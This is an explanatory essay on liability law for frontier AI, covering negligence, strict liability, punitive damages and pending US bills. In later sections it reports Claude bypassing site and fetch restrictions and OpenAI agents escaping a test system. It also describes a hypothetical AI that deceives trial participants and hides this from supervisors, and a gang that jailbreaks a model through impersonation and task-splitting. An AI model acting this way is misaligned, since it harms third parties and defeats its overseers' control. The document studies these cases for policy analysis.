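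The best-known modern decision on abnormally dangerous activities came from a chemical leak near Chicago. In January 1979 American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and highly toxic liquid used to make plastics and fibres, into a railway tank car in Louisiana. The car leaked about 4,000 gallons in a yard belonging to the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, and some 3,000 people had to leave their homes. According to the trial court's *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.* (1987), the railway's documents showed a clean-up cost of $981,022.75.

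The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable. He gave most weight to the location, because the yard was next to a residential area and the leak had contaminated that area's water supply. The Seventh Circuit reversed him in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990), in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner.

Posner started from the third factor, whether care can eliminate the risk. If it can, he reasoned, negligence liability already gives people enough reason to prevent accidents. Strict liability becomes useful when care is not enough and harm can be reduced only by moving the activity, changing it or doing less of it. His model was an 1822 case about a balloonist who came down in a New York vegetable garden, where a crowd trampled the crops. Balloonists of the time could not steer well enough to avoid such accidents, but they could fly somewhere less crowded.

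Posner saw the tank car differently. Acrylonitrile does not eat through a well-maintained car, so he concluded that carelessness had caused the leak. Sending chemicals around Chicago might mean longer journeys on worse track, which could cause more accidents. Cyanamid was also the shipper, not the railway. Posner suggested, too, that the inappropriate use of land near the yard might be "residential living".

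The later proceedings cast doubt on Posner's confidence in negligence. When the case returned to the trial court, the railway asked for judgment on the ground that Cyanamid had been careless. Cyanamid produced evidence that debris on the track or vandals might have damaged the car, and the judge denied the railway's request. Several companies had handled the car, and it was hard to prove which of them, if any, was at fault. Sykes notes that Posner's opinion failed to deal with this problem, though the problem does not by itself prove the case for strict liability.

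Sykes thinks Posner reached a sensible result by unconvincing reasoning. If careful handling prevents all leaks, strict liability and negligence give the shipper the same reason to be careful, so there is no strong reason to prefer either. If some leaks happen despite careful handling, strict liability makes the shipper pay for them, but it also gives people nearby less reason to protect themselves, for example by living further away. Sykes also rejects the location factor, because a court that can tell whether a location is inappropriate can also tell whether choosing it was negligent. He would have given more weight to the railway's agreement to carry dangerous chemicals.

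Carl Bogus is much harsher in *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History* (2023), which argues that the opinion has discouraged courts from treating activities as abnormally dangerous, even when businesses impose large risks on others. Levmore, in *Richard Posner, the Decline of the Common Law, and the Negligence Principle*, is more sceptical of Posner's power to shape the law. Posner was a federal judge applying Illinois law, and state courts decide what state law is. But they can still find his reasoning persuasive, and law schools teach it widely.

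Posner left room for strict liability where an accident destroys the evidence. He distinguished *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972) on that ground, a case in which the Washington Supreme Court had applied strict liability after a petrol tanker exploded. That reasoning fits a steamboat boiler better than a leaking tank car. But lost evidence is a reason to help the victim prove fault, and a presumption of negligence also does that.

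### When employers had to pay regardless of fault

Courts argued about strict liability mostly on principle, with little evidence of how it affected safety. Better evidence comes from workplaces, where American legislatures imposed a form of strict liability on almost every large industry within about ten years.

Before workers' compensation, an injured worker had to prove that his employer was negligent, usually with testimony from fellow workers, who were reluctant to speak against their employer. Even if he proved it, he could lose if a fellow worker had caused the accident, if the danger was a normal part of the job, or if he had been careless himself. *The Irony of Reform* (Fishback 2006) reports that nearly all states replaced this system with workers' compensation in the 1910s. Employers then had to pay up to two-thirds of lost earnings after any serious accident at work, whoever was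 at fault. In return, workers generally lost the right to sue for full damages.

Supporters of workers' compensation wanted to treat injuries as a cost of production. *Compendium Chp 3 Theories and Objectives of Workmens Compensation* (2021) puts injuries in the same category as wages, machinery and materials. In *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway* (1911), New York's highest court ruled that making an employer pay without fault took his property without due process of law. Two years later, the state's voters amended its constitution to allow compensation without fault.

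Workers' compensation laws would not necessarily have made work safer. Chelius, in *The Control of Industrial Accidents* (1974), starts from an imaginary labour market in which workers know every danger and can bargain at no cost. In that market, dangerous jobs pay higher wages, so employers already bear the cost of accidents. Compensation moves this cost from wages to payments after an injury, and employers spend the same amount on safety as before.

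The result changes if workers underestimate the danger. Suppose that a machine guard costs $8 a year per worker and prevents injuries that would cost each worker an average of $15. Fully informed workers would accept $15 less in wages once the guard was in place, so the employer would buy it. Workers who did not know about the danger would not have asked for extra pay, and the employer would save nothing by removing it. A law that made him pay two-thirds of the cost of injuries would save him $10 for each guarded worker, and he would buy the guard. (The figures are again invented.)

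Workers may also take less care when compensation covers more of their losses from an injury, and in some jobs their own care matters more than anything the employer can do. The effect of compensation on accidents therefore depends on whether workers or employers can prevent them with less effort and expense.

Studies of the early laws found opposite results in different industries. James Chelius's *Liability for Industrial Accidents* (1976) compared deaths from machinery accidents across states before and after they changed their laws, measuring each state against the general trend. Deaths fell in states that moved away from negligence. Price Fishback's *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987) made a similar comparison for coal mines, using the different times at which states changed their laws, and found that the rate of fatal accidents rose.

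Fishback's explanation is that mine owners could not easily control how miners worked. A factory owner could protect everyone who used a machine by putting a guard on it, but a coal miner worked in his own underground room, which the foreman visited only briefly. The miner decided when to stop digging and prop up the roof, and because the company usually paid him by the ton, time spent on props reduced his earnings. For the owner, paying compensation could be cheaper than hiring enough supervisors to watch every room. Compensation could also have made miners a little less worried about injury and so less likely to stop and check the roof, even though few can have seen a payment to their widows as a reason to risk death.

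Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi studied a much later period in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989). They used a 1982 survey of workers and new records of deaths at work to compare fatality rates where compensation was more and less generous. They estimated that death rates would have been over 20 percent higher without workers' compensation. By then, large employers' insurance premiums depended partly on their own accident records, so they could expect to pay less if they prevented deaths.

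That figure is less certain than it sounds because every state had workers' compensation in the 1980s, so Moore and Viscusi had to infer the effect of removing it from differences in benefit levels. In reality, abolishing it would probably bring back lawsuits, which would also give employers some reason to prevent accidents. Their study nevertheless found an effect in the same direction as Chelius's, using a different period and method. The coal mines are an exception, but there is a plausible explanation for it.

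As a neighbour rather than a worker, Losee had no wage that could rise to reflect the danger from the paper mill, and he could do very little to keep its boiler from exploding. Making the mill pay would have given its owners a new reason to take care without making Losee much less careful.

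## How strict liability changes what a company spends on safety

Workers' compensation probably made factories safer because employers had to pay for injuries and could do something to prevent them. Economists use a simple model to work out when a liability rule has this effect. Under that model, strict liability works better than negligence for many AI accidents, as long as the company can pay for the harm. No company could pay for the largest AI harms.

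### Precautions plus expected damages

The legal economist Steven Shavell sets out the model in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). A company spends *x* a year on precautions, *p*(*x*) is the yearly probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* is the harm the accident does. The best level of spending for society is the one with the lowest total cost:

total cost = *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

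Under strict liability, the company pays for both its precautions and any harm it causes. It therefore has a financial reason to choose the level of precaution that minimizes the expected total of the two costs, which is also the best level for everyone.

Suppose that a developer's model could cause a $500 million accident, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a chain of hospitals, and that the developer can choose among four safety programmes. (The figures are invented.)

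| Yearly spending | Yearly risk | Expected harm per year | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | $20 million | $20 million |
| $5 million | 2% | $10 million | $15 million |
| $12 million | 0.5% | $2.5 million | $14.5 million |
| $25 million | 0.4% | $2 million | $27 million |

Strict liability leads the developer to spend $12 million. It would not spend $25 million, because the extra $13 million would reduce expected damages by only $500,000.

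Under negligence, how much a developer spends on safety depends on what a court can check. Suppose the $5 million programme consists of standard tests that an expert witness can confirm, while the next $7 million pays for work that is hard to verify afterwards, such as following up odd test results. The court can then demand only the $5 million programme. A developer that runs it owes nothing after an accident, so it spends no more, and the accident is four times as likely as under strict liability.

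The total cost is only $500,000 a year higher when the company spends $5 million on safety than when it spends $12 million. The bigger difference is in who bears that cost, because under negligence strangers bear $10 million a year in expected harm without compensation.

If courts could verify the $12 million programme, negligence would produce the same precautions as strict liability. The developer would spend $12 million to escape liability rather than spend $5 million and expect to pay $10 million in damages. But if courts demanded too much, such as the $25 million programme, the developer would do better to spend $12 million and pay for its accidents. To set the right standard, a court has to know what each precaution costs and how well it works. Under strict liability, it needs to know only the cause and size of the harm.

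A presumption of negligence like the one in the 1838 steamboat act would not close this gap, because the developer could rebut it by proving it had run the standard tests.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that after a road accident, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects them to question AI companies just as narrowly, asking whether a company used well-established safety techniques. That would give companies little reason to invent better ones, which is a serious weakness in a field where some of the best precautions may not exist yet.

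A negligence rule can also lead companies to spend more on safety than the example suggests. Shavell points out that when courts misjudge how careful companies were, companies may take more care than the law requires. A developer that cannot predict what a jury will think of its tests might therefore spend more than $5 million.

### Whether to release the product at all

Liability also affects a company's activity level, meaning how much of a risky thing it does. For a frontier developer, this includes how many models it releases and how many people can use them.

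Suppose the developer is considering a second product that has the same risks and safety costs and would earn $9 million a year before safety spending. Under negligence, the developer spends $5 million on safety and keeps $4 million, while the product imposes $10 million a year in expected harm on other people. Under strict liability, precautions and damages would cost the developer at least $14.5 million, so it would not release the product. A product earning $20 million would go ahead under either rule.

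Courts with better information would reduce this problem but not remove it. Even if they could enforce the $12 million programme, a company would still go ahead with a product earning $13 million, although the remaining $2.5 million of expected harm would exceed its $1 million profit. This is because a negligence court judges how carefully a company did something, and seldom whether it should have done it so often. Shavell first made this argument in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

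The argument applies to common activities as well as rare ones. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, criticises courts for usually confining strict liability to the rare ones. Only a few companies train frontier models, but many people and businesses use them, so it could matter a great deal whether a court treats the activity as training or use.

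But profit can be a poor measure of what a product is worth. If the $9 million product also gave other people $10 million a year in benefits they did not pay for, strict liability would block a product worth having. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung raise this concern about AI in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), and it resembles the best defence of the New York court's refusal to make a paper mill pay for the damage its boiler caused. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that governments can subsidise the benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes. That is the better solution where officials can identify the benefits, as in medical research, but it is harder where the benefits are small and spread over millions of users.

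Victims' behaviour also affects risk. Shavell shows that no ordinary liability rule leads both injurers and victims to limit risky activity enough, because whoever does not bear the loss has too little reason to hold back. As the contrast between factories and coal mines suggests, strict liability works best when the injurer's choices affect the risk more than the victim's do. The case for it is therefore stronger for an epidemic that a terrorist starts with a model's help than for a cyberattack on a hospital. The hospital can keep its software up to date, but people infected in the epidemic can do very little to protect themselves.

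### Customers and competitors

Companies have reasons to prevent accidents even without lawsuits. Customers who can see that a product is dangerous will pay less for it or go elsewhere, but that pressure does little to protect people who aren't customers.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the customers' side of this. One AI provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. The firms, not the provider, are directly harmed when a chatbot misbehaves, but the provider can charge more for a safer model. Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little because it does not capture the full benefit of a safer model.

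In Tsoy's model, making the provider liable leads to much the same result, since the provider can pass the cost on in its fees. A legal minimum level of safety does increase investment, although a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market. But Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, and the accidents in the model cost the firms money rather than injuring strangers, so it is better evidence about rude or unreliable chatbots than about weapons.

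Competition among developers can weaken even strict liability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. Suppose, in the $500 million example, that the $12 million programme also delays the release and shifts $4 million in profit to an equally careful rival. The developer's total cost under that programme rises to $18.5 million, so it chooses the $5 million programme, which has a total cost of $15 million. Society still does best with the $12 million programme, because the $4 million has only moved from one company to another.

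*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly models companies racing to build advanced AI, separating the danger each company imposes on everyone from the contest to arrive first. Liability can make a company pay for the danger, but the company still gains by beating its rivals. A rule that made all of them wait would reduce the loss of customers from waiting, which is one argument for regulation alongside liability.

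Both are theoretical models, and neither measures how lawsuits have changed any AI company's spending. The evidence from workers' compensation is more direct, although it comes from very different industries.

### When the harm is larger than the company

The model assumes that a liable company can pay, which a judgment-proof one cannot. AI start-ups may be judgment-proof even against ordinary accidents.

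In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell shows that a company treats everything it owns as the largest possible penalty. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it cannot lose more than $100 million. The results for the $500 million accident change in the same way if the developer has less money:

| What the developer can pay | Spending under strict liability | Spending under negligence |
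|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| $200 million | $0 | $5 million |
| $300 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $500 million | $12 million | $5 million |

When a developer can pay at most $200 million, negligence produces more safety than strict liability. Without precautions, the developer expects to pay 4 percent of that, or $8 million a year. Under strict liability, the $5 million programme would halve this amount, saving only $4 million, so the developer would not buy it. Under negligence, the programme would save the full $8 million. Shavell finds that this holds generally, because taking care frees a company from liability under negligence but only makes liability less likely under strict liability. Applying strict liability to every small AI company could therefore reduce safety unless the law also required insurance or specific precautions.

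Even a rich company may not expect to pay for all the harm it causes. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved. If the developer expected to pay for a $500 million accident only 60 percent of the time, it would treat the accident as costing $300 million and spend $5 million on safety. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues for higher awards in such cases. Dividing the harm by the chance of having to pay gives an award of about $833 million, which would bring the developer back to the $12 million programme.

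Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm. That is equivalent to 100,000 deaths at $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but a developer that can pay at most $50 billion has an expected liability of only $50 million a year.

A precaution that cost $200 million a year and halved the risk would save society $500 million a year but the developer only $25 million, so the developer would have no financial reason to buy it. A negligence rule would not help much, because the developer might spend up to $50 million a year to escape liability altogether, far less than the precaution costs.

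The developer would also gain nothing from a safeguard that cut the number of deaths from a million to 100,000, because the company would be bankrupt either way. Weil makes this point in Noema magazine, where he compares building frontier AI with keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite.

Shavell discusses remedies including safety regulation, compulsory insurance and prison sentences, and also suggests a tax equal to the expected harm. A company that could never pay $1 trillion after a disaster might well afford $1 billion a year beforehand. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil objects that nobody can measure the danger of a newly released model well enough to tax it. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, whereas every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage. He would rather wait until a model has done some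 harm and then estimate how much worse it could have been.

### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes punitive damages when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that suggests a catastrophe was possible. The award would reflect the risk the company had taken as well as the victim's loss. The company would pay for that risk after smaller accidents, which it can afford, because it could not pay for a catastrophe in full.

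His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

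The same method could close the gap in the trillion-dollar example. The developer is liable for only $50 million of the $1 billion in expected annual harm, which leaves $950 million a year uncovered. If smaller, related accidents happen in 5 percent of years, the award has to be $950 million ÷ 0.05, or $19 billion, which the developer can pay. If they happen in only 1 percent of years, the award has to be $95 billion, more than the developer can pay.

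The limit for this developer is 1.9 percent a year, where the award reaches $50 billion. Below that, Weil's remedy recovers only part of the missing money, though that part can still be large. At 1 percent, the threat of losing $50 billion would add $500 million a year to the developer's expected costs, ten times what it faced from the catastrophe itself.

The clinical-trial award equals the expected harm of the catastrophe, so it would be large enough only if a smaller accident were certain to happen first. If only one in twenty systems capable of such a catastrophe first revealed its faults in an accident the company could pay for, the award would have to be twenty times as large, or $40 billion.

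In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a fuller formula for one victim's punitive award:

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> ÷ *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> ÷ *E*<sub>A</sub>)

- *N* is the expected harm too large for the company to pay.
- *C*<sub>P</sub> is this victim's ordinary compensation.
- *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total payable harm that the company's conduct was expected to cause.
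- *E*<sub>P</sub> measures how far precautions against this victim's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if halving the expected injury also halves the risk, and 0.2 if it cuts the risk by only 10 percent.
- *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average of that measure across all the payable injuries.

*C*<sub>T</sub> is an expected amount, so it includes the chance that the smaller accidents happen, and the formula gives the correct award of $19 billion when that chance is 5 percent a year. But Weil also suggests that courts could estimate *C*<sub>T</sub> from the harm the system has actually done. In this example, that would cut the award to $950 million and the expected payment to $47.5 million a year, so the company would again avoid nearly all of the cost. A law based on the formula would have to define *C*<sub>T</sub> as the expected amount.

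The award also depends heavily on how likely the jury thinks the catastrophe was. If it put the risk at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the award would fall from $19 billion to $1.9 billion. Weil answers that companies respond to the average award they expect, so random errors matter little as long as juries do not consistently guess too high or too low. He adds that regulators also have to estimate the risk, and must do it before anything has gone wrong. That is partly right, but regulators can often manage with a rougher estimate. A steamboat inspector could see that a pressure test was worth its cost without knowing the exact chance of an explosion.

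American law is a further obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary compensation. In the clinical-trial example, punitive damages are 200 times ordinary compensation. Courts have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's simpler 1998 proposal, and Weil thinks his own would probably need legislation.

### Hiding small accidents

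Large punitive awards would give developers a strong reason to prevent small accidents, whether or not this made a catastrophe less likely. For example, a developer could filter out the kinds of deception that lead to lawsuits without changing the model's tendency to deceive people. Weil says in the AXRP interview that he worries about this.

The formula is designed to make such tricks unprofitable. Suppose the developer halves the frequency of small accidents, from 5 percent a year to 2.5 percent, without changing the risk of catastrophe. The required award doubles from $19 billion to $38 billion, so the developer still expects to pay $950 million a year. It can lower that amount only by reducing the risk of catastrophe. The formula also sets the highest awards for injuries whose prevention would do most to prevent a catastrophe.

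This reply works only while the developer can pay the larger award. Once small accidents happen in fewer than 1.9 percent of years, it can't, and making them rarer saves it money. Cutting their frequency to 1 percent would reduce expected punitive damages from $950 million to $500 million, and eliminating them would reduce the damages to zero. Weil acknowledges that a developer could escape punitive damages by eliminating payable harm completely, but in this example the developer starts saving money well before that. A company confident that it could hide every small failure would have no financial reason to remove the larger danger.

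He also accepts that his approach works badly if smaller accidents rarely precede catastrophes. He argues that companies don't need to experience many small accidents, because expecting to be sued is enough to change their behaviour. But that expectation has to be realistic, and a developer that expects its first serious failure to be a catastrophe can ignore the threat of punitive damages.

### What Claude did on other people's websites

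Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) provides some evidence on how common smaller incidents are. It describes four kinds of behaviour by the company's model Claude during tests and internal work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool.

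Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the incidents had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

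These incidents count against the idea that an AI system will give no sign of trouble before a disaster. A model that works around a restriction to finish a task resembles, on a small scale, a model that escapes its operators' control. But resemblance is weak evidence about probability. Suppose that 1 percent of models are dangerous, and that 90 percent of dangerous models work around a restriction during testing. If 60 percent of harmless models do the same, seeing it happen raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent. If only 5 percent of harmless models do it, the chance rises to about 15 percent. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

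The incidents also aren't evidence of whether a terrorist could use Claude to make a weapon. A model might follow its operators' instructions perfectly and still give dangerous help to someone who deceived it. Punitive damages for failures to follow instructions would therefore give a company little reason to prevent this kind of misuse.

Most of these incidents also would not have led to a lawsuit worth bringing, because Weil's remedy requires a victim with a real loss, and the losses here were minimal. Early warnings can be common even when few accidents cause enough harm to support a claim for damages.

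Anthropic's response illustrates why *E*<sub>P</sub> would be hard to estimate. Cutting off web access prevents similar incidents in those tests and would also limit the damage a more dangerous model could do there. But it does not remove the model's tendency to work around restrictions or reduce the risk when customers use Claude with web access. A court would have to decide how much credit to give the company for such a precaution.

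Anthropic published these incidents itself. A company that feared a $19 billion award might be less willing to publish incidents, or even to look for them. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise a similar concern about negligence law, under which a company may avoid investigating risks because its records could help prove it careless. They suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, or treat doing so as evidence of care. Weil's plan would need such a rule even more than ordinary negligence law does.

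### Gap-filler or centrepiece?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think lawsuits should fill gaps in the regulation of frontier AI. If they had to choose, they would probably prefer regulation. Weil wants liability to be the main tool, with regulation covering what it misses.

Both sides agree that liability covers harms no regulator thought of and gives companies a reason to do more than the rules require. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that many courts in many states are harder for an industry to influence than one agency. That would be an advantage in frontier AI, where the developers are few and all powerful companies.

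They also describe how liability could worsen the problem of overconfidence. A company responds to the damages it expects, so the company most willing to release a dangerous model may be the one that most underestimates the danger. In the trillion-dollar example, a developer that believed the yearly risk was 1 in 100,000 would expect to pay only $500,000 a year, instead of $50 million. Regulation can require precautions even from overconfident companies. Weil would deal with overconfidence through compulsory insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake checks the company's estimate.

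They also object that courts are slow. Years or even decades can pass between an accident and a final judgment, and most cases settle without a ruling that other companies can learn from. Weil agrees that judge-made law may be too slow. He wants legislatures to announce strict liability and punitive damages in advance, so that companies change their behaviour before the first case.

They disagree most deeply about what regulators know. Weil argues that nobody can yet write a set of rules that would make very capable AI safe, so the law should give companies a reason to find out how to make it safe. But the same ignorance weakens his remedy, because juries would have to put a price on the catastrophic risk. Regulation can also help without guaranteeing safety, since a required test that detects some dangerous models is useful even if it misses others.

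Weil also concedes that liability alone is not enough. In one of his examples, a company releases its model openly and helps foreign competitors catch up. Other companies then rush, and one of them causes an accident. No court would make the first company pay for the accident. He also accepts that governments may have to help companies protect their models from hackers working for foreign states.

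Weil's case for strict liability is strong for accidents that a victim can trace to a developer who can pay for them, and regulation would have trouble matching its effect on precautions that officials cannot see. For catastrophes, van der Merwe and colleagues have the stronger argument as long as American law lacks the punitive damages Weil proposes. Without them, the developer in the trillion-dollar example bears only 5 percent of the expected harm, even under strict liability.

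## What victims of frontier AI can claim now, and what the bills would change

American law has no special rule for harm that people do with a frontier model. A victim has to rely on negligence or product liability, or persuade a judge to treat AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. Courts have barely begun to decide how any of these theories apply to AI. Lawmakers have proposed bills that would make such claims easier, and a few that would block some of them.

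### An attack on a hospital network

Suppose a gang of extortionists asks a frontier model to find a weakness in software that twelve hospitals share. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, but the gang poses as the hospitals' security contractor and splits the job into innocent-looking pieces. The model finds a flaw and writes the code to exploit it. The attack shuts down the hospitals' computers for a week and costs them $80 million in income. An ambulance has to take a stroke patient to another hospital an hour away, and the delay leaves her paralysed on one side.

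The gang owes her damages under any rule, but it works from abroad and nobody can identify it. The hospitals may also owe her damages if they neglected their security. Of the three, the developer has by far the most money.

To win in negligence, the patient must first show that the developer owed her a duty of care. The law seldom requires anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime, but it does require people to avoid creating unreasonable risks themselves. Her lawyer would argue that the developer created such a risk by releasing the model, while the developer's lawyer would argue that the attack was the gang's act. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers it unsettled whether AI companies have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm (quoted in Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for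 Models Gone Rogue*).

She must then prove a breach, meaning that a reasonable developer would have acted differently. Such a developer might have checked who was asking for attack code, or watched for users splitting a job across several conversations. Courts usually start from what other companies do, but they can find a whole industry careless. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although the industry had no custom of carrying them.

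Causation may be harder to prove. The patient has to show that the attack would probably have failed without the developer's mistake. Suppose the gang had a 30 percent chance of breaking in by itself and the model raised this to 80 percent. Of every 100 attempts with the model, 80 would succeed, and 50 of those would have failed without it, so the attack on her hospital probably would have failed too. If the gang's own chance had been 50 percent, only 30 of the 80 would have failed, and she would lose. The model's help therefore has to more than double the chance of success. A court will rarely have such figures, though the developer's logs may show how much of the work the model did.

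The developer can also argue that if its model had refused, the gang would have used another company's. That defence grows stronger as models that anyone can download become more capable.

Finally, the developer can argue that a criminal, rather than its own carelessness, caused the patient's injury. Judges have often held that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, but they make an exception when the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked that crime. A developer that tests its models for hacking ability and trains them to refuse hackers would struggle to argue that this attack was unforeseeable. No American court appears to have decided whether the exception applies to an AI developer.

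The hospitals have a weaker claim than the patient, even though their loss may be larger, because courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial losses.

### Whether a model is a product

Product liability lets a person sue the manufacturer of a defective product without having bought it. In 1873, New York's highest court rejected Harvey Losee's claim of this kind against the makers of the boiler that exploded, but it changed its position in 1916.

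Product liability comes closest to being strict for manufacturing flaws, where one item leaves the factory worse than its design. A model that behaves as its developer built it can be defective only in its design or its warnings. In design cases, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless. The patient would need to show that a better safeguard would have stopped the gang without making the model useless to real security staff, who ask many of the same questions.

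She would also have to show that the model is a product. The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned the suicide of a 14-year-old who used a chatbot app. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, a federal court in Florida let the claim go ahead and treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned defects in the app, not the ideas or expressions in it. The American Law Institute's Restatement excludes services from product liability, but according to its notes, many commentators want software to count as a product.

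The distinction in *Garcia* could hurt the hospital patient. She might argue that the defect was a failed safeguard, which is a feature of the product. The developer would reply that the harm came from the content of the model's answers. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product, although two readers who relied on it had needed liver transplants. The patient could fairly answer that a book cannot write a working attack for a particular hospital network, but *Garcia* does not settle the matter. The victim in that case was also the app's user, whereas here the user is the criminal.

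The court in *Garcia* allowed a claim to proceed without deciding who was at fault. As of December 2025, no court had decided liability in the chatbot cases, according to Bexis (2025), a lawyers' blog on product liability. Seven suits filed in California in 2025 allege that OpenAI caused or contributed to users' suicides, according to slides from George Mason University (2026). None of these suits concerns a user's attack on a stranger.

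### Whether building a model is abnormally dangerous

Under strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity, the patient would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The Restatement's tests for such an activity are mainly whether serious danger remains despite reasonable care and whether the activity is in common use. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if careful use of AI agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

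The patient would argue that frontier AI is not in common use because few companies train it. The developer would reply that a billion people use it in everyday life. The developer would also borrow Posner's reasoning about the leaking tank car, arguing that negligence liability is enough if a better safeguard would have stopped the gang, and that hospitals can protect themselves by updating their software.

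The gang's crime might matter less here than in negligence. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves near Anchorage blew up an explosives store to hide their theft, and the Alaska Supreme Court still held the companies responsible for the store strictly liable. It reasoned that such a crime was part of what made storing explosives dangerous. A court that accepted the comparison could reason the same way about a model that can write cyberattacks. But courts have classed work with explosives as abnormally dangerous for more than a century, and none appears to have classed frontier AI that way. This is probably the weakest of the hospital patient's three claims. It would be stronger for the victims of an engineered epidemic, who could have done almost nothing to protect themselves.

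### Agents that act on their own, and a suit for a halt

Some incidents involve no criminal. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) when they broke out of the test system and into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible.

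Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, explains that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. Weil warned in the same article that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. Weil's warning identifies a gap in criminal law but is too pessimistic about civil suits. If OpenAI's agents had shut down the hospitals during a test, the patient could have sued OpenAI for running the test carelessly, and the company would have had no gang to blame.

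California's AB 316 also stops a defendant from blaming the AI's autonomy for the harm, according to Humanoid Liability, a website on robot law. The defendant can still argue that it took ordinary care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that the AI did not cause it.

Another kind of lawsuit asks the court to prevent harm instead of ordering compensation for it. *Claims Journal* reported in November 2026 that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity.

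Such a case can start before anyone dies, and a halt would work even against a company that couldn't pay for a catastrophe. But California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The nonprofits are also asking a judge to decide whether a whole industry should keep developing its main product, which courts normally leave to legislatures. Even if the nonprofits won, the hospital patient would receive nothing, because the unfair competition law provides no damages.

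### The Senate push of September 2026

On 30 September 2026, senators held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, argued that people who recklessly make a product that crashes a hospital emergency room should be responsible for the harm. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm testified that state tort law could already support claims, but still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

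Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of AI. But Roll Call reported that most of the other Republicans on the panel stayed close to President Trump's position and worried about falling behind China, while Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards. The day before, the White House had announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding".

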